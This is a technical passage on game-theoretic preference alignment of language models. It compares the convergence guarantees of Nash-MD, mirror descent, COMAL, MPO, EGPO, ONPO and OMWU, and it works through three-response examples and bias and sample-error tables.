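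The effect on the distance from equilibrium is clearest with infinitely small steps. Let π*_β be the regularised equilibrium and measure time t as the sum of the step sizes so far. Then

d/dt KL(π*_β ‖ π) = −β [KL(π*_β ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π*_β)].

The win rates cancel because, in a symmetric constant-sum game, the difference between two policies has zero payoff against itself. The payoffs therefore move the policy around the equilibrium without changing its distance from it. Only the penalty changes that distance, and it always reduces it. When β = 0, the distance stays constant and the policy follows the closed orbits of unpenalised play.

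In the game between A, B and C, one loop near the equilibrium takes about 63 units of this time. With β = 0.01, the policy spirals inwards, and each loop cuts the KL distance to about 28% of what it was. With β = 0.1, the policy nearly reaches the equilibrium before it completes a loop. The table shows the run from the previous section repeated with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, with the same uniform start and large step of η = 5.

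| Round | A | B | C | KL distance from regularised equilibrium | KL distance in the unpenalised run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.049 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.452 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.027 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.510 | 0.202 | 0.288 | 0.015 | 0.154 |
| 5 | 0.459 | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.004 | 0.212 |
| 9 | 0.432 | 0.206 | 0.362 | 0.0003 | 0.306 |
| 13 | 0.438 | 0.193 | 0.368 | 0.00003 | 0.385 |

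A penalty does not guarantee convergence at every step size. With β = 0.01 and the same η = 5, each round near the equilibrium pushes the policy away from it by more than the penalty pulls it back.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD, a variant in which the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. Each round has three steps.

1. Form the geometric mixture π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
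2. Find each response's win rate against the mixture, P(y ≻ π_mix).
3. Update from the mixture: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)).

A geometric mixture averages the two models' log-probabilities, so a response that is very unlikely under either model stays unlikely under the mixture. The mixture also minimizes the weighted sum of KL divergences to the two models.

With β = 0.1, η = 1, a uniform reference and a current policy of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) over A, B and C, the mixture gives the reference a weight of 0.1 and equals (0.765, 0.118, 0.118). Against this mixture, A wins 52.4% of the time, B 29.4% and C 55.3%. Multiplying the mixture by the exponentials of these win rates and rescaling gives a new policy of (0.781, 0.096, 0.124). C gains probability because it beats the dominant A, while B loses probability.

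Theorem 1 of Munos and colleagues says that each such round satisfies

KL(π*_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*_β ‖ π_t) + 2η²,

and that with step sizes η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)) the final policy satisfies

KL(π*_β ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)).

The theorem assumes exact win rates and a tabular policy. It does not depend on the number of responses or on how unlikely any of them is under the reference. The starting policy doesn't matter either, because the first step size is 1/β, which makes the first mixture equal to the reference.

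The proof follows the round's two movements. Forming the mixture changes the distance by a bounded amount:

KL(π*_β ‖ π_mix) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*_β ‖ π_t) + ηβ [KL(π*_β ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_mix ‖ π_ref)].

The update from the mixture then adds at most η[1/2 − P(π*_β ≻ π_mix)] + 2η², by the standard analysis of mirror descent. Adding the two inequalities combines the win rate and the two reference penalties into η[1/2 − P_β(π*_β ≻ π_mix)]. This term is never positive, because the equilibrium policy gets at least one half against any opponent in the regularised game, and dropping it leaves the theorem's first inequality. The opponent must be the mixture because the first step, to the mixture, produces a penalty on π_mix, which matches the opponent's penalty in P_β only if the opponent is π_mix.

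At β = 0.1, the bound is 800/(T + 1), so guaranteeing a KL distance of 0.01 takes about 80,000 exact updates. That guarantee is still fairly loose, because by Pinsker's inequality any response's win rate against the final policy could differ by up to 7 percentage points from its win rate against the equilibrium. Halving β quadruples the number of updates, and at β = 0.01 the number is about 8 million.

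The constant 2 is larger than necessary. Hoeffding's lemma, which gave the η²/8 in the regret bound, also applies to this update and replaces 2η² with η²/8. The bound on the distance becomes 1/(2β²(T + 1)), and the number of updates required falls from 80,000 to 5,000.

With a fixed step size, the bound levels off at 2η/β, and the algorithm itself also stops short of the equilibrium. Setting π_{t+1} = π_t in the update shows that the mixture settles at the equilibrium for a stronger penalty, β/(1 − ηβ), and the policy settles at the best penalised reply to that mixture. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, saw Nash-MD stall this way in simulations with exact updates and a fixed mixing weight of 0.125. Shrinking the steps removes the error but slows the later rounds, which is why the theorem's rate is only 1/T.

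The mixture is also hard to sample from when responses are text. A language model produces one token at a time, and Munos and colleagues mix the two models' next-token distributions at each position. This gives a different policy from the mixture over whole responses, which is the only one the theorem covers. Suppose both models begin with "yes" or "no" equally often and agree on everything that follows "yes". After "no", one model picks the first of two endings 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time. An even geometric mixture of whole responses begins with "yes" 62.5% of the time, because the models' disagreement makes both "no" responses less likely. Mixing token by token gives "yes" 50% of the time.

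### Playing the current policy instead of the mixture

Plain mirror descent on the regularised game differs from Nash-MD only in that it plays against π_t instead of π_mix. An earlier theorem shows that its last iterate converges if the steps are small enough. Munos and colleagues, however, did not expect last-iterate convergence even for tabular policies, and Zhou and colleagues list mirror descent as converging only on average.

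Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning...*, studied magnetic mirror descent for games such as poker. Each player chooses the policy that maximises

P(π ≻ π_t) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t).

The reference is the "magnet" of the name. Sokota and colleagues prove that these updates are identical to mirror descent on the regularised game with a step size of η/(1 + ηβ). For η up to β/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value, they also prove that

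KL(π*_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*_β ‖ π_1)/(1 + ηβ)^t.

Subtracting one half from every win probability leaves the updates unchanged and makes L equal to one half, so η can be as large as 4β. The starting distance, KL(π*_β ‖ π_ref), is at most 1/(2β), because the equilibrium policy scores at least one half against the reference in the regularised game and its win probability cannot exceed one. For β = 0.1, the distance starts at 5 or less and falls by a factor of 1.04 per update, reaching 0.01 after about 160 updates regardless of the number of responses.

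For exact updates, this guarantees much faster convergence than Nash-MD does, because mirror descent stops exactly at π*_β for any fixed step size, so the steps never have to shrink. Experiments agree with the theory. Sokota and colleagues measured exponential convergence on four matrix games built from positions in the board game Diplomacy, the largest with 50 moves for each player. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, mirror descent did about as well as their own method, which adds a look-ahead step, at larger values of β.

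The step limit is a worst case, and the example above with A, B and C converged with a step more than ten times as large. The mixture may still help for reasons outside these theorems. In Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiments with real language models, which a later section covers, some mixing beat pure self-play.

### From single responses to conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) extends the regularised game to conversations. A model takes H turns, and after each one a user or a software tool gives a reply that the model does not control. Raters compare two complete conversations that began with the same prompt, rather than single turns, because the value of a turn often depends on what comes later. For example, a clarifying question looks worse than a direct answer until the user's reply makes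 a better answer possible.

The game is the same as before, with whole conversations in place of responses. The penalty is the KL divergence between the distributions of conversations that the policy and the reference produce. Given the same conversation so far, the user responds in the same way to both models, so the user's response probabilities cancel and the penalty equals the expected sum of the KL divergences between the two models' responses at each turn.

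Each update needs a payoff for every possible turn, which Shani and colleagues define as the probability that the finished conversation beats the opponent's, minus the expected penalties from that turn onwards. The opponent's conversation starts from the original prompt, not from the current turn, because a good policy has to beat conversations that took a different course from the beginning. Shani and colleagues prove that the difference between two policies' regularised payoffs against an opponent is a sum of differences at individual turns. Mirror descent can therefore run separately at each point in the conversation and still solve the whole game.

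Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), plays against the current policy. Its final policy satisfies

KL(π*_β ‖ π_T) ≤ (32H/(T + 1)) · max(1/β², H² ln²(1/p_min)),

where p_min is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference gives to any turn. This probability enters because the slope of the penalty contains log(π_t/π_ref), which the proof bounds by its worst possible value. For language models that value is very large. With β = 0.1 and p_min = 10⁻¹², a KL distance of 0.01 takes about 2.4 million updates for one turn and 2.4 billion for ten, since the bound grows with the cube of H. For a single turn, the dependence on p_min comes from the method of proof, as the bound of Sokota and colleagues for the same update does not have it. The theorem also covers a single response written token by token, with each token as a turn, but H is then in the hundreds.

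Shani and colleagues tested a neural-network version in which a teacher model instructs a simulated student. The variant that plays the geometric mixture did best. The judge preferred it to RLHF trained on whole conversations 86% of the time with 3-billion-parameter models and 71% of the time with 770-million-parameter models. The judge was Gemini Ultra, which had also supplied the training preferences, so the result shows how well training fitted that model's preferences. They suggest that the mixture helps because it is more random than the current policy, so two samples from it differ more and comparing them is more informative.

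### How far the regularised equilibrium is from the original one

The penalty makes the final policy converge, but to a policy that some rival can usually beat in the original game. The size of this bias follows from the definition of equilibrium. Since π*_β is the best penalised reply to itself, no rival π' gets more than one half against it in the regularised game. Rearranging that condition gives

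P(π' ≻ π*_β) − 1/2 ≤ β [KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π*_β ‖ π_ref)].

If the reference is uniform over N responses, no rival policy's KL divergence from it exceeds ln N, so the exploitability is at most β ln N. For any other reference, the bound on a rival's winning margin depends on its KL divergence from the reference, so a rival further from the reference may win by more.

The equilibrium's own formula also gives each response's exact advantage:

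P(y ≻ π*_β) − 1/2 = β [ln(π*_β(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π*_β ‖ π_ref)].

The strongest rival is thus the response whose probability has grown by the largest factor relative to the reference. The penalty has stopped training from raising that probability further. The table gives the solution to the equation for A, B and C with a uniform reference.

| β | A | B | C | Strongest rival | Exploitability | Limit β ln 3 |
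|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.324 | A | 0.064 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | A | 0.022 | 0.110 |
| 0.01 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 0.487 | C | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | all tie | 0 | 0 |

At β = 1, the policy is hardly better than the uniform reference, which has an exploitability of 0.067. As β falls, A's share first rises and then drops. A does best against a uniform opponent, so a strongly penalised policy favours A. C's advantage over A affects the policy only once the penalty is weak.

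For text, the bound is tight only against rivals close to the reference. The next table lists the highest win rate that the simpler form of the bound, β KL(π' ‖ π_ref), allows for each of three rivals from the previous section.

| Rival | KL distance from reference | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of responses with total reference probability 1/1,000 | 6.9 | no limit | 56.9% | 50.7% |
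| One response with reference probability 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | no limit | 77.6% | 52.8% |
| One 20-token string, uniform reference | 216 | no limit | no limit | 71.6% |

A better algorithm cannot remove this bias. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that Nash-MD and its successors all target the same regularised equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026), which applies magnetic mirror descent to games with hidden information, also notes that a fixed magnet keeps exploitability bounded away from zero however long training lasts.

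Developers can reduce the bias by choosing a smaller β, but this slows convergence. Suppose they want an exploitability of at most 0.01 with three responses, and allow half of it for the bias and half for stopping before full convergence. They then need β ≈ 0.0046, which matches the rule that Zhou and colleagues use for their algorithm. At that β, the bound for mirror descent is about 120,000 updates, and Nash-MD's published bound is nearly 8 billion (about 480 million with the sharper constant). The bound for the average policy of unpenalised play is only 5,500. These are all upper limits, but they indicate how many more updates it takes to guarantee a result for the final policy using only a fixed penalty.

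### Whether the penalty is worth having anyway

A common reply is that developers would want the penalty even if convergence did not require it, because the preference model is less reliable far from its training data, which often come from the reference policy. On this view, the bias is harmless because only policies far from the reference can beat the regularised equilibrium by much, and their measured win rates are the least reliable.

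A result from Shani and colleagues fits this argument. When they trained on ratings of single turns, Nash-MD won about 37% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF. They attribute this to an inaccurate preference model, since Nash-MD optimized toward that model's equilibrium while RLHF stayed closer to the reference. They did not test this explanation by varying the penalty.

The reply relies on KL distance from the reference to indicate where the preference model is wrong, but it is a rough guide at best. A response can be rare under the reference but common in the comparison data, for instance if the developers collected responses from several models. The preference model can also be wrong about responses that the reference often produces, such as long or flattering ones, and the penalty offers little protection against those errors.

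The penalty also holds back real improvements. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response W to response L, the preference model has this exactly right, and the reference model answers W only 1% of the time. The regularised equilibrium multiplies the reference's odds of answering W by e^(m/β), where m is the margin over one half, here 0.1. At β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 2.7, and the trained model answers W 2.7% of the time. A model that always answered W would beat it in almost 60% of comparisons. At β = 0.01, the trained model answers W 99.6% of the time. The right β for this prompt depends on how far developers trust the 60% figure, while the β that makes training converge quickly depends on the step size and the cycles in the game, so the two values may differ.

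## Reaching the equilibrium of the original game: moving anchors, look-ahead steps and optimism

A fixed reference policy makes the final policy converge, but usually to one that another policy can beat. One fix is to move the reference to the latest solution and solve the game again. Another is to keep the update rule simple but have the learner respond to a prediction of its opponent's next policy. Both address the same problem with plain multiplicative weights, which is that its policies can cycle around the equilibrium without converging to it.

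### Replying to the new policy instead of the old one

In plain self-play the learner computes win rates against its current policy and then moves. Its opponent is a copy of itself, so the opponent has moved too, and the win rates are already out of date. This lag is what pushes the policy outward from the equilibrium. An ideal update would use win rates against the policy it is about to reach:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t+1})).

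Optimisation theorists call this a proximal-point step. The new policy appears on both sides, so a learner has to solve for it. Taking logarithms and averaging them under any equilibrium π* gives an exact account of the progress:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) − η [P(π* ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2].

The bracket is never negative, because an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any policy. The distance to equilibrium therefore falls at every step by at least the distance the policy moved, however large η is. If every response has positive probability, the policy stops moving only when all responses have the same win rate against it, and such a policy is an equilibrium.

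### Moving the reference

With η = 1/β, the proximal-point step gives the equilibrium of the regularised game whose reference is π_t. A learner can therefore take the step by solving that game with the tools from the previous section, then make the solution the new reference and repeat. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO), independently proposed this for language models. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to Nemirovski's "conceptual prox-method" of 2004 and note that similar methods have trained strong game-playing systems, including one for the board game Stratego.

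The table shows the game between A, B and C with β = 0.1 and a uniform first reference. Each row is the exact solution of a regularised game that uses the row above as its reference.

| Reference | A | B | C | KL distance from equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.087 | 0.067 |
| First solution | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Second solution | 0.428 | 0.133 | 0.439 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
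| Third solution | 0.374 | 0.120 | 0.506 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

With a fixed reference, the method would have stopped at the first solution. Moving the reference roughly halves the KL distance to the equilibrium each time, without any need to reduce β. Near the equilibrium of this game, each new reference divides the distance by about 1 + (0.1/β)². This factor is 101 when β = 0.01, but each regularised game then takes much longer to solve. The games are easy to solve at β = 1, but it takes about 70 of them to halve the distance.

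Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in the first version of *COMAL*, with three responses whose equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Mirror descent without a penalty spiraled outward, and mirror descent with a fixed reference converged to a point that wasn't the equilibrium. COMAL shrank the gap by about ten orders of magnitude over about 4,000 updates.

Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues states that the KL distance to equilibrium never increases from one reference to the next, and that the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game. It assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly the responses the starting model can produce. Theorem 3 allows approximate solutions if each makes enough progress. Theorem 1 gives no convergence rate. Their published rate, of order 1/ε² updates up to logarithmic factors for an error of ε, is for a different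 procedure that solves one regularised game with β proportional to ε.

Wang and colleagues also prove convergence to the original equilibrium (Theorem 3.4), assuming the game for each reference is solved exactly. Their practical algorithm changes the reference after a set number of updates, but its proof (Theorem 3.7) lets that number go to infinity, which again amounts to an exact solution. In an appendix, they derive a duality gap of order 1/√K after K references, but the proof replaces the KL divergence with squared Euclidean distance, so it does not cover the algorithm's multiplicative updates.

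The average of the references does have a simple convergence rate. Chaining the proximal-point steps shows that no response y beats the average of K solutions by more than β ln(1/π_1(y))/K, where π_1 is the starting policy. For A, B and C with β = 0.1, averaging eleven solutions guarantees a policy with exploitability of at most 0.01. Both this bound and the steady fall in KL distance hold without any assumption about which responses the equilibrium uses.

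When developers move the reference, the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the original model. It limits how far the policy moves in each stage, but the total change over many stages can be arbitrarily large. Developers who added the penalty because they distrusted the preference model far from its data therefore lose that protection.

### Looking one step ahead

Guessing the next policy takes less computation than solving for it. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step, computes win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using those win rates. Here is one such step in the game between A, B and C, with no penalty and η = 5.

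| | A | B | C | KL distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.087 |
| Win rate against the current policy | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.467 | |
| Policy after a plain step | 0.452 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.116 |
| Win rate against that policy | 0.555 | 0.419 | 0.490 | |
| Policy after a look-ahead step | 0.448 | 0.227 | 0.325 | 0.066 |

B and C do equally well against the uniform policy, so a plain step lowers their probabilities equally. The trial policy contains more A, which C beats and B loses to. The look-ahead step uses win rates against the trial policy, so it moves towards the equilibrium, whereas the plain step moved away from it. It needs a second set of win rates per update.

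Zhou and colleagues apply the method to the regularised game in Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO). With c again standing for whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one, an update is

log π_trial(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t) + c,

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_trial) + c.

Their analysis allows for errors in the win rates. It assumes that the errors average zero, are independent across responses, and are sub-Gaussian with variance parameter σ², meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with that variance. Theorem 1 states that, for N responses and η ≤ 1/(β + 2N + 1), the expected KL distance after T updates satisfies

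E[KL(π*_β ‖ π_T)] ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T KL(π*_β ‖ π_0) + 4σ² ln(3N)/β.

With exact win rates, the second term vanishes and the final policy converges exponentially fast to the regularised equilibrium. With noise, it converges at the same speed to within a fixed distance, which can be large. For N = 1,000 and β = 0.01, the noise term is about 3,200σ², so keeping it below 0.01 takes about 80,000 comparisons for each response in each of the two sets of win rates. The bound on this distance does not shrink with the step size η, although small steps should average out much of the noise. The theorem's bound on the duality gap is weaker still, with a noise term that grows with N²/β².

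Theorem 2 uses this to bound the duality gap in the original game. With exact win rates, a uniform reference and β = ε/(4 ln N), the final policy has a gap of at most ε after on the order of 1/(ηε) updates, up to logarithmic factors. EGPO is therefore still biased by its fixed reference, but it converges fast enough that a very small β is practical.

### The step-size condition

The speed of convergence depends on η, whose upper limit shrinks as the number of responses N grows. With N = 1,000 and β = 0.01, η can be at most 1/2001.01, so each update reduces the error bound by at most about 0.0005%, and halving it takes about 139,000 updates. The previous section's theorem for plain mirror descent guarantees the same reduction in about 1,700. Zhou and colleagues list the rate for the original game as 1/ε up to logarithmic factors, which omits a factor of at least 2N from 1/η.

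For exact updates this factor is avoidable. Suppose a policy moves by d, the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities. No response's win rate against it then changes by more than d/2, whatever the number of responses, and by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence of the move is at least d²/2. Putting these two facts into the standard analysis of extragradient steps shows that the terms penalising movement absorb the error in the prediction for any η up to 2/(1 + 2β). At that step size,

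KL(π*_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*_β ‖ π_t)/(1 + 2β).

Tiapkin and colleagues proved a rate of this kind for Nash Mirror Prox, the algorithm in the first version of their paper, then titled *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*. Mirror prox is the extragradient method with KL divergence as the distance measure. This rate also does not depend on the number of responses.

The next table compares the guarantees. The last two columns give the number of updates needed for the final policy's exploitability in the original game to be at most 0.01. These counts are for a uniform reference policy, with half the error allowed for the penalty and half for stopping early.

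| Exact updates | Halving the KL distance, 1,000 responses, β = 0.01 | Exploitability 0.01, 3 responses | Exploitability 0.01, 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mirror descent | 1,700 | 120,000 | 5.6 million |
| Look-ahead, step limit from EGPO's theorem | 139,000 | 15,000 | 33 million |
| Look-ahead, η = 2/(1 + 2β) | 35 | 1,100 | 8,200 |

Each look-ahead update needs two sets of win rates, so the last row should be doubled when comparing it with the first. Even doubled, it is much lower, because the number of updates grows with 1/β instead of 1/β². For three responses, it is also lower than the 5,500 rounds after which unpenalised play guarantees the same exploitability for its average policy.

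Text is a harder case than the table suggests because the reference is the supervised model, and a small β gives a guarantee only against rivals at a moderate KL distance from that model.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods save the second set of win rates by reusing those from the previous round as the prediction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, call their version Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). It keeps two policies. An auxiliary policy π′_t takes ordinary multiplicative-weights steps, and the policy that plays runs one step ahead of it:

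π_t(y) ∝ π′_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t−1})),

π′_{t+1}(y) ∝ π′_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

Eliminating the auxiliary policy leaves a single rule,

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})]).

This is optimistic multiplicative weights, or OMWU. It counts the latest win rates twice and subtracts the previous ones, so it extrapolates the trend by one round. The table gives the KL distance from equilibrium for A, B and C, without a penalty and with η = 5. The first step of the optimistic run is a plain one because there is no trend to extrapolate yet.

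| Round | Plain | Look-ahead | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.066 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.052 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.045 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.212 | 0.038 | 0.059 |

With a more cautious η = 1, look-ahead and optimistic updates both shrink the distance by about 1% per round near the equilibrium, but the optimistic update uses half as many win rates.

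Zhang and colleagues' theorem, however, covers only the average policy. Each round's prediction error is the change in win rates since the previous round, and in self-play this change is at most the distance the policy has just moved. The same movement enters the regret bound with a minus sign, and for small enough η the two cancel. Regret then stays below a constant instead of growing with √T, so the average policy's duality gap falls as 1/T.

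Their stated bound is 4√D/T, where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one, and η is at most one half. This bound cannot be right when D is large. Suppose there are only two responses, and one always wins but starts with probability 10⁻¹², so D = 27.6. With η = 1/2, the winner's log-odds rise by a quarter per round, and after 100 rounds the average policy still almost always gives the losing response. The average policy's duality gap is therefore close to 1, while the stated bound is 0.21. The cancellation argument gives a bound of 4D/T, up to a small constant, whenever the cap on η applies, which is 1.1 in this example.

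With the corrected bound, reaching an exploitability of 0.01 takes about 220 rounds for three responses and 43,000 for strings of 20 tokens, one twenty-fifth as many as with multiplicative weights. The algorithm nevertheless outputs its last policy, which Zhang and colleagues explain by pointing to common practice.

ONPO drops the reference penalty because it would add log-probability ratios to the changes between rounds, which the movement terms cannot offset, so the cancellation would fail. Zhang and colleagues argue that the penalty is unnecessary anyway, since each step stays close to the last policy. Staying close at each step is a weak substitute for the penalty, because the policy can still move far over many steps.

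Averaging is easy if the learner never trains a network. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples a set of responses to a prompt from the reference model, compares all the pairs, and solves the resulting small game with the same two-step optimistic update. The policy is then a short list of probabilities, which can be averaged directly. For 100 responses and a target of 0.05, its theorem gives 195 rounds. The solution can include only the sampled responses.

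### When the last optimistic policy converges

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that OMWU's final policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game without any penalty. They assume exact win rates and an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. If ηL < 1/2, where L is the largest margin over one half in any comparison, the KL distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially after a burn-in period.

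Both the burn-in and the later rate depend on the game through p, the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the run approaches, and a constant C. Each policy has a ratio of the largest win-rate margin against it to its distance from equilibrium, and C is the smallest such ratio over all policies. When C is small, some policy far from equilibrium loses by only a small margin, so it gets only a weak signal to move. For long enough runs and fixed η, the burn-in grows with N²/(C⁴p⁶), and the exponential rate is proportional to η²p³C². During the burn-in, response probabilities that have become exponentially small have to grow back.

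For the game with A, B and C, p is 1/6 and the constant C is 0.15. With η = 1, and ignoring unspecified constant factors, the theorem gives a burn-in of about 77,000 rounds, after which the distance halves about every 4,300 rounds. Near the equilibrium, the distance actually halves about every 70 rounds, so the theorem's bound is very loose. It still greatly improves on the earlier result of Wei and colleagues, whose burn-in contains a factor of N^(4/p), which is 3²⁴ in this game.

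For the assumption to hold for text, raters would have to judge every response, even a random string of tokens, as tied with the equilibrium policy. A single reliably bad response breaks the assumption, and a language model can produce a huge number of them.

Even with gibberish responses removed, there is usually no equilibrium that uses every response. The margins over one half form a matrix in which the entry for y against y′ is minus the entry for y′ against y. An equilibrium that uses every response is a vector of positive probabilities whose product with this matrix is zero. If the number of responses is even, there is almost never a non-zero vector whose product with the matrix is zero. If the number is odd, there is typically one such vector up to scale, but it gives an equilibrium of this kind only if its entries all have the same sign. When the margins are random and equally likely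 to favour either side, every pattern of signs is equally likely, so the chance is 1 in 4 for three responses and about 1 in 1,000 for eleven. A cycle of three responses always has such an equilibrium, which makes it an unusually favourable example.

COMAL's Theorem 1 also assumes an equilibrium that uses every response, because a neural network normally gives every string some probability, but the KL distance in COMAL falls even without this assumption. For OMWU, the theorem of Wei and colleagues instead requires the equilibrium to be unique, which is more plausible for text. Exact duplicates are harmless because the update keeps their ratio fixed, so they act as one response. Near-duplicates can leave the equilibrium unique but make the constants in the convergence bound extremely bad.

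### Why the wait can be arbitrarily long

Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, showed that better proofs alone cannot remove such constants. According to Chen and colleagues, the paper shows that last-iterate convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of algorithms that includes OMWU, even when each player has only two moves. A guarantee for the final policy of these algorithms therefore cannot depend only on the number of responses and rounds.

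A preference game with three responses shows how this happens. Let raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and C to A just 50.1% of the time. The equilibrium gives A and C almost one half each and B about 0.17%, so Chen and colleagues' theorem applies. Start OMWU from equal probabilities with η = 1. The course of the run follows from a continuous approximation:

- Within about 100 rounds, A dominates, B has almost disappeared and the policy's exploitability is below 0.001.
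- C gains on A very slowly and overtakes it after about 1,800 rounds. B has kept losing all this time, and its probability has fallen to about 10⁻⁹³.
- C's lead now makes B the strongest rival, but B needs as long to recover as it took to decline. At round 3,500 the policy's exploitability is about 0.2.

A developer would have an excellent policy after 1,000 rounds of training but a bad one after 3,000. If C's margin over A were a thousand times smaller, the same changes would take about a thousand times as long. As in plain self-play, B recovers only if the updates are exact.

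This happens because the sum of all earlier payoffs still determines OMWU's probabilities, even though OMWU corrects for the last round. Moving the reference has the same weakness, because chaining its steps also gives every old payoff full weight. A fixed penalty gradually reduces the weight of old payoffs, so the look-ahead bound of 1,100 updates for three responses covers this game too. That bound is for reaching an accuracy chosen in advance, and further training does not improve that accuracy. It is still more useful to a developer with a limited budget than the guarantees that OMWU and COMAL converge to the exact equilibrium under their assumptions.

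### The rates side by side

The table lists what each theorem establishes for exact win rates and tabular policies. It includes INPO, the method from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), which runs mirror descent on the regularised game. The last column uses the definition of Zhou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, who call a method nested if every policy update requires minimising a separate loss. A neural network can minimise that loss only approximately, and the errors may accumulate.

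| Method | Target game | Policy covered | Rate | Main assumptions | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Original | Average | Gap of order 1/√T | None on the game | No |
| ONPO | Original | Average | Gap of order D/T | Finite D | Yes |
| OMWU | Original | Final | Exponential after burn-in, constants depend on the game | An equilibrium uses every response | No |
| COMAL | Original | Final | None for a moving reference | An equilibrium uses every response the starting model can give | Yes |
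| MPO | Original | Final | None with KL divergence | Exact solution of each regularised game | Yes |
| EGPO | Regularised | Final | Error shrinks by 1 − ηβ per update | η ≤ 1/(β + 2N + 1) | No |
| EGPO with small β | Original, to within ε | Final | Order 1/(ηε) updates | As above, with a uniform reference | No |
| Nash Mirror Prox | Regularised | Final | Error shrinks by 1/(1 + 2β) per update | None on the game | Yes |
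| Mirror descent, fixed reference | Regularised | Final | Error shrinks by 1/(1 + 4β²) per update | Small steps | No |
| INPO | Regularised | Final | Order 1/T | Policy stays close to the reference | Yes |
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Final | At most 8/(β²(T + 1)) | Shrinking steps | Yes |

In their published tables, Zhou and colleagues list MPO as converging to the original equilibrium without a rate, while Chen and colleagues give it a last-iterate rate of order 1/δ² for a duality gap of δ. That rate probably comes from the appendix theorem that uses Euclidean distance. Both tables list ONPO's guarantee as applying to the average policy. Zhou and colleagues single out the assumption in the INPO row because nobody has verified that the policy stays close to the reference during training.

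## Learning the game from a limited number of comparisons

The convergence theorems so far assume that the learner knows every win probability, except EGPO's, which allows noisy win rates if the errors average to zero. Developers have only a finite set of comparisons, so they fit an estimate P̂ of the preference function and then solve the game that P̂ defines. A rival policy may beat the resulting policy because training stopped before reaching that game's equilibrium, or because the estimated game has a different equilibrium from the real one.

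### Computation error and statistical error

For any policy π,

exploitability(π) ≤ [max over y of P̂(y ≻ π) − 1/2] + max over y of |P(y ≻ π) − P̂(y ≻ π)|.

The first term is the computation error, which more updates can drive to zero. The second is the statistical error, which only better data can reduce. If every estimated probability is within e of the truth, the statistical error is at most e.

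In the game between A, B and C, raters prefer C to A 60% of the time. The table shows what happens when the learner gets only that probability wrong and solves the estimated game exactly.

| Estimated chance that C beats A | Equilibrium of the estimated game (A, B, C) | Exploitability in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (correct) | (0.333, 0.167, 0.500) | 0 |
| 0.625 | (0.320, 0.200, 0.480) | 0.012 |
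| 0.65 | (0.308, 0.231, 0.462) | 0.023 |
| 0.70 | (0.286, 0.286, 0.429) | 0.043 |
| 0.48 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.100 |

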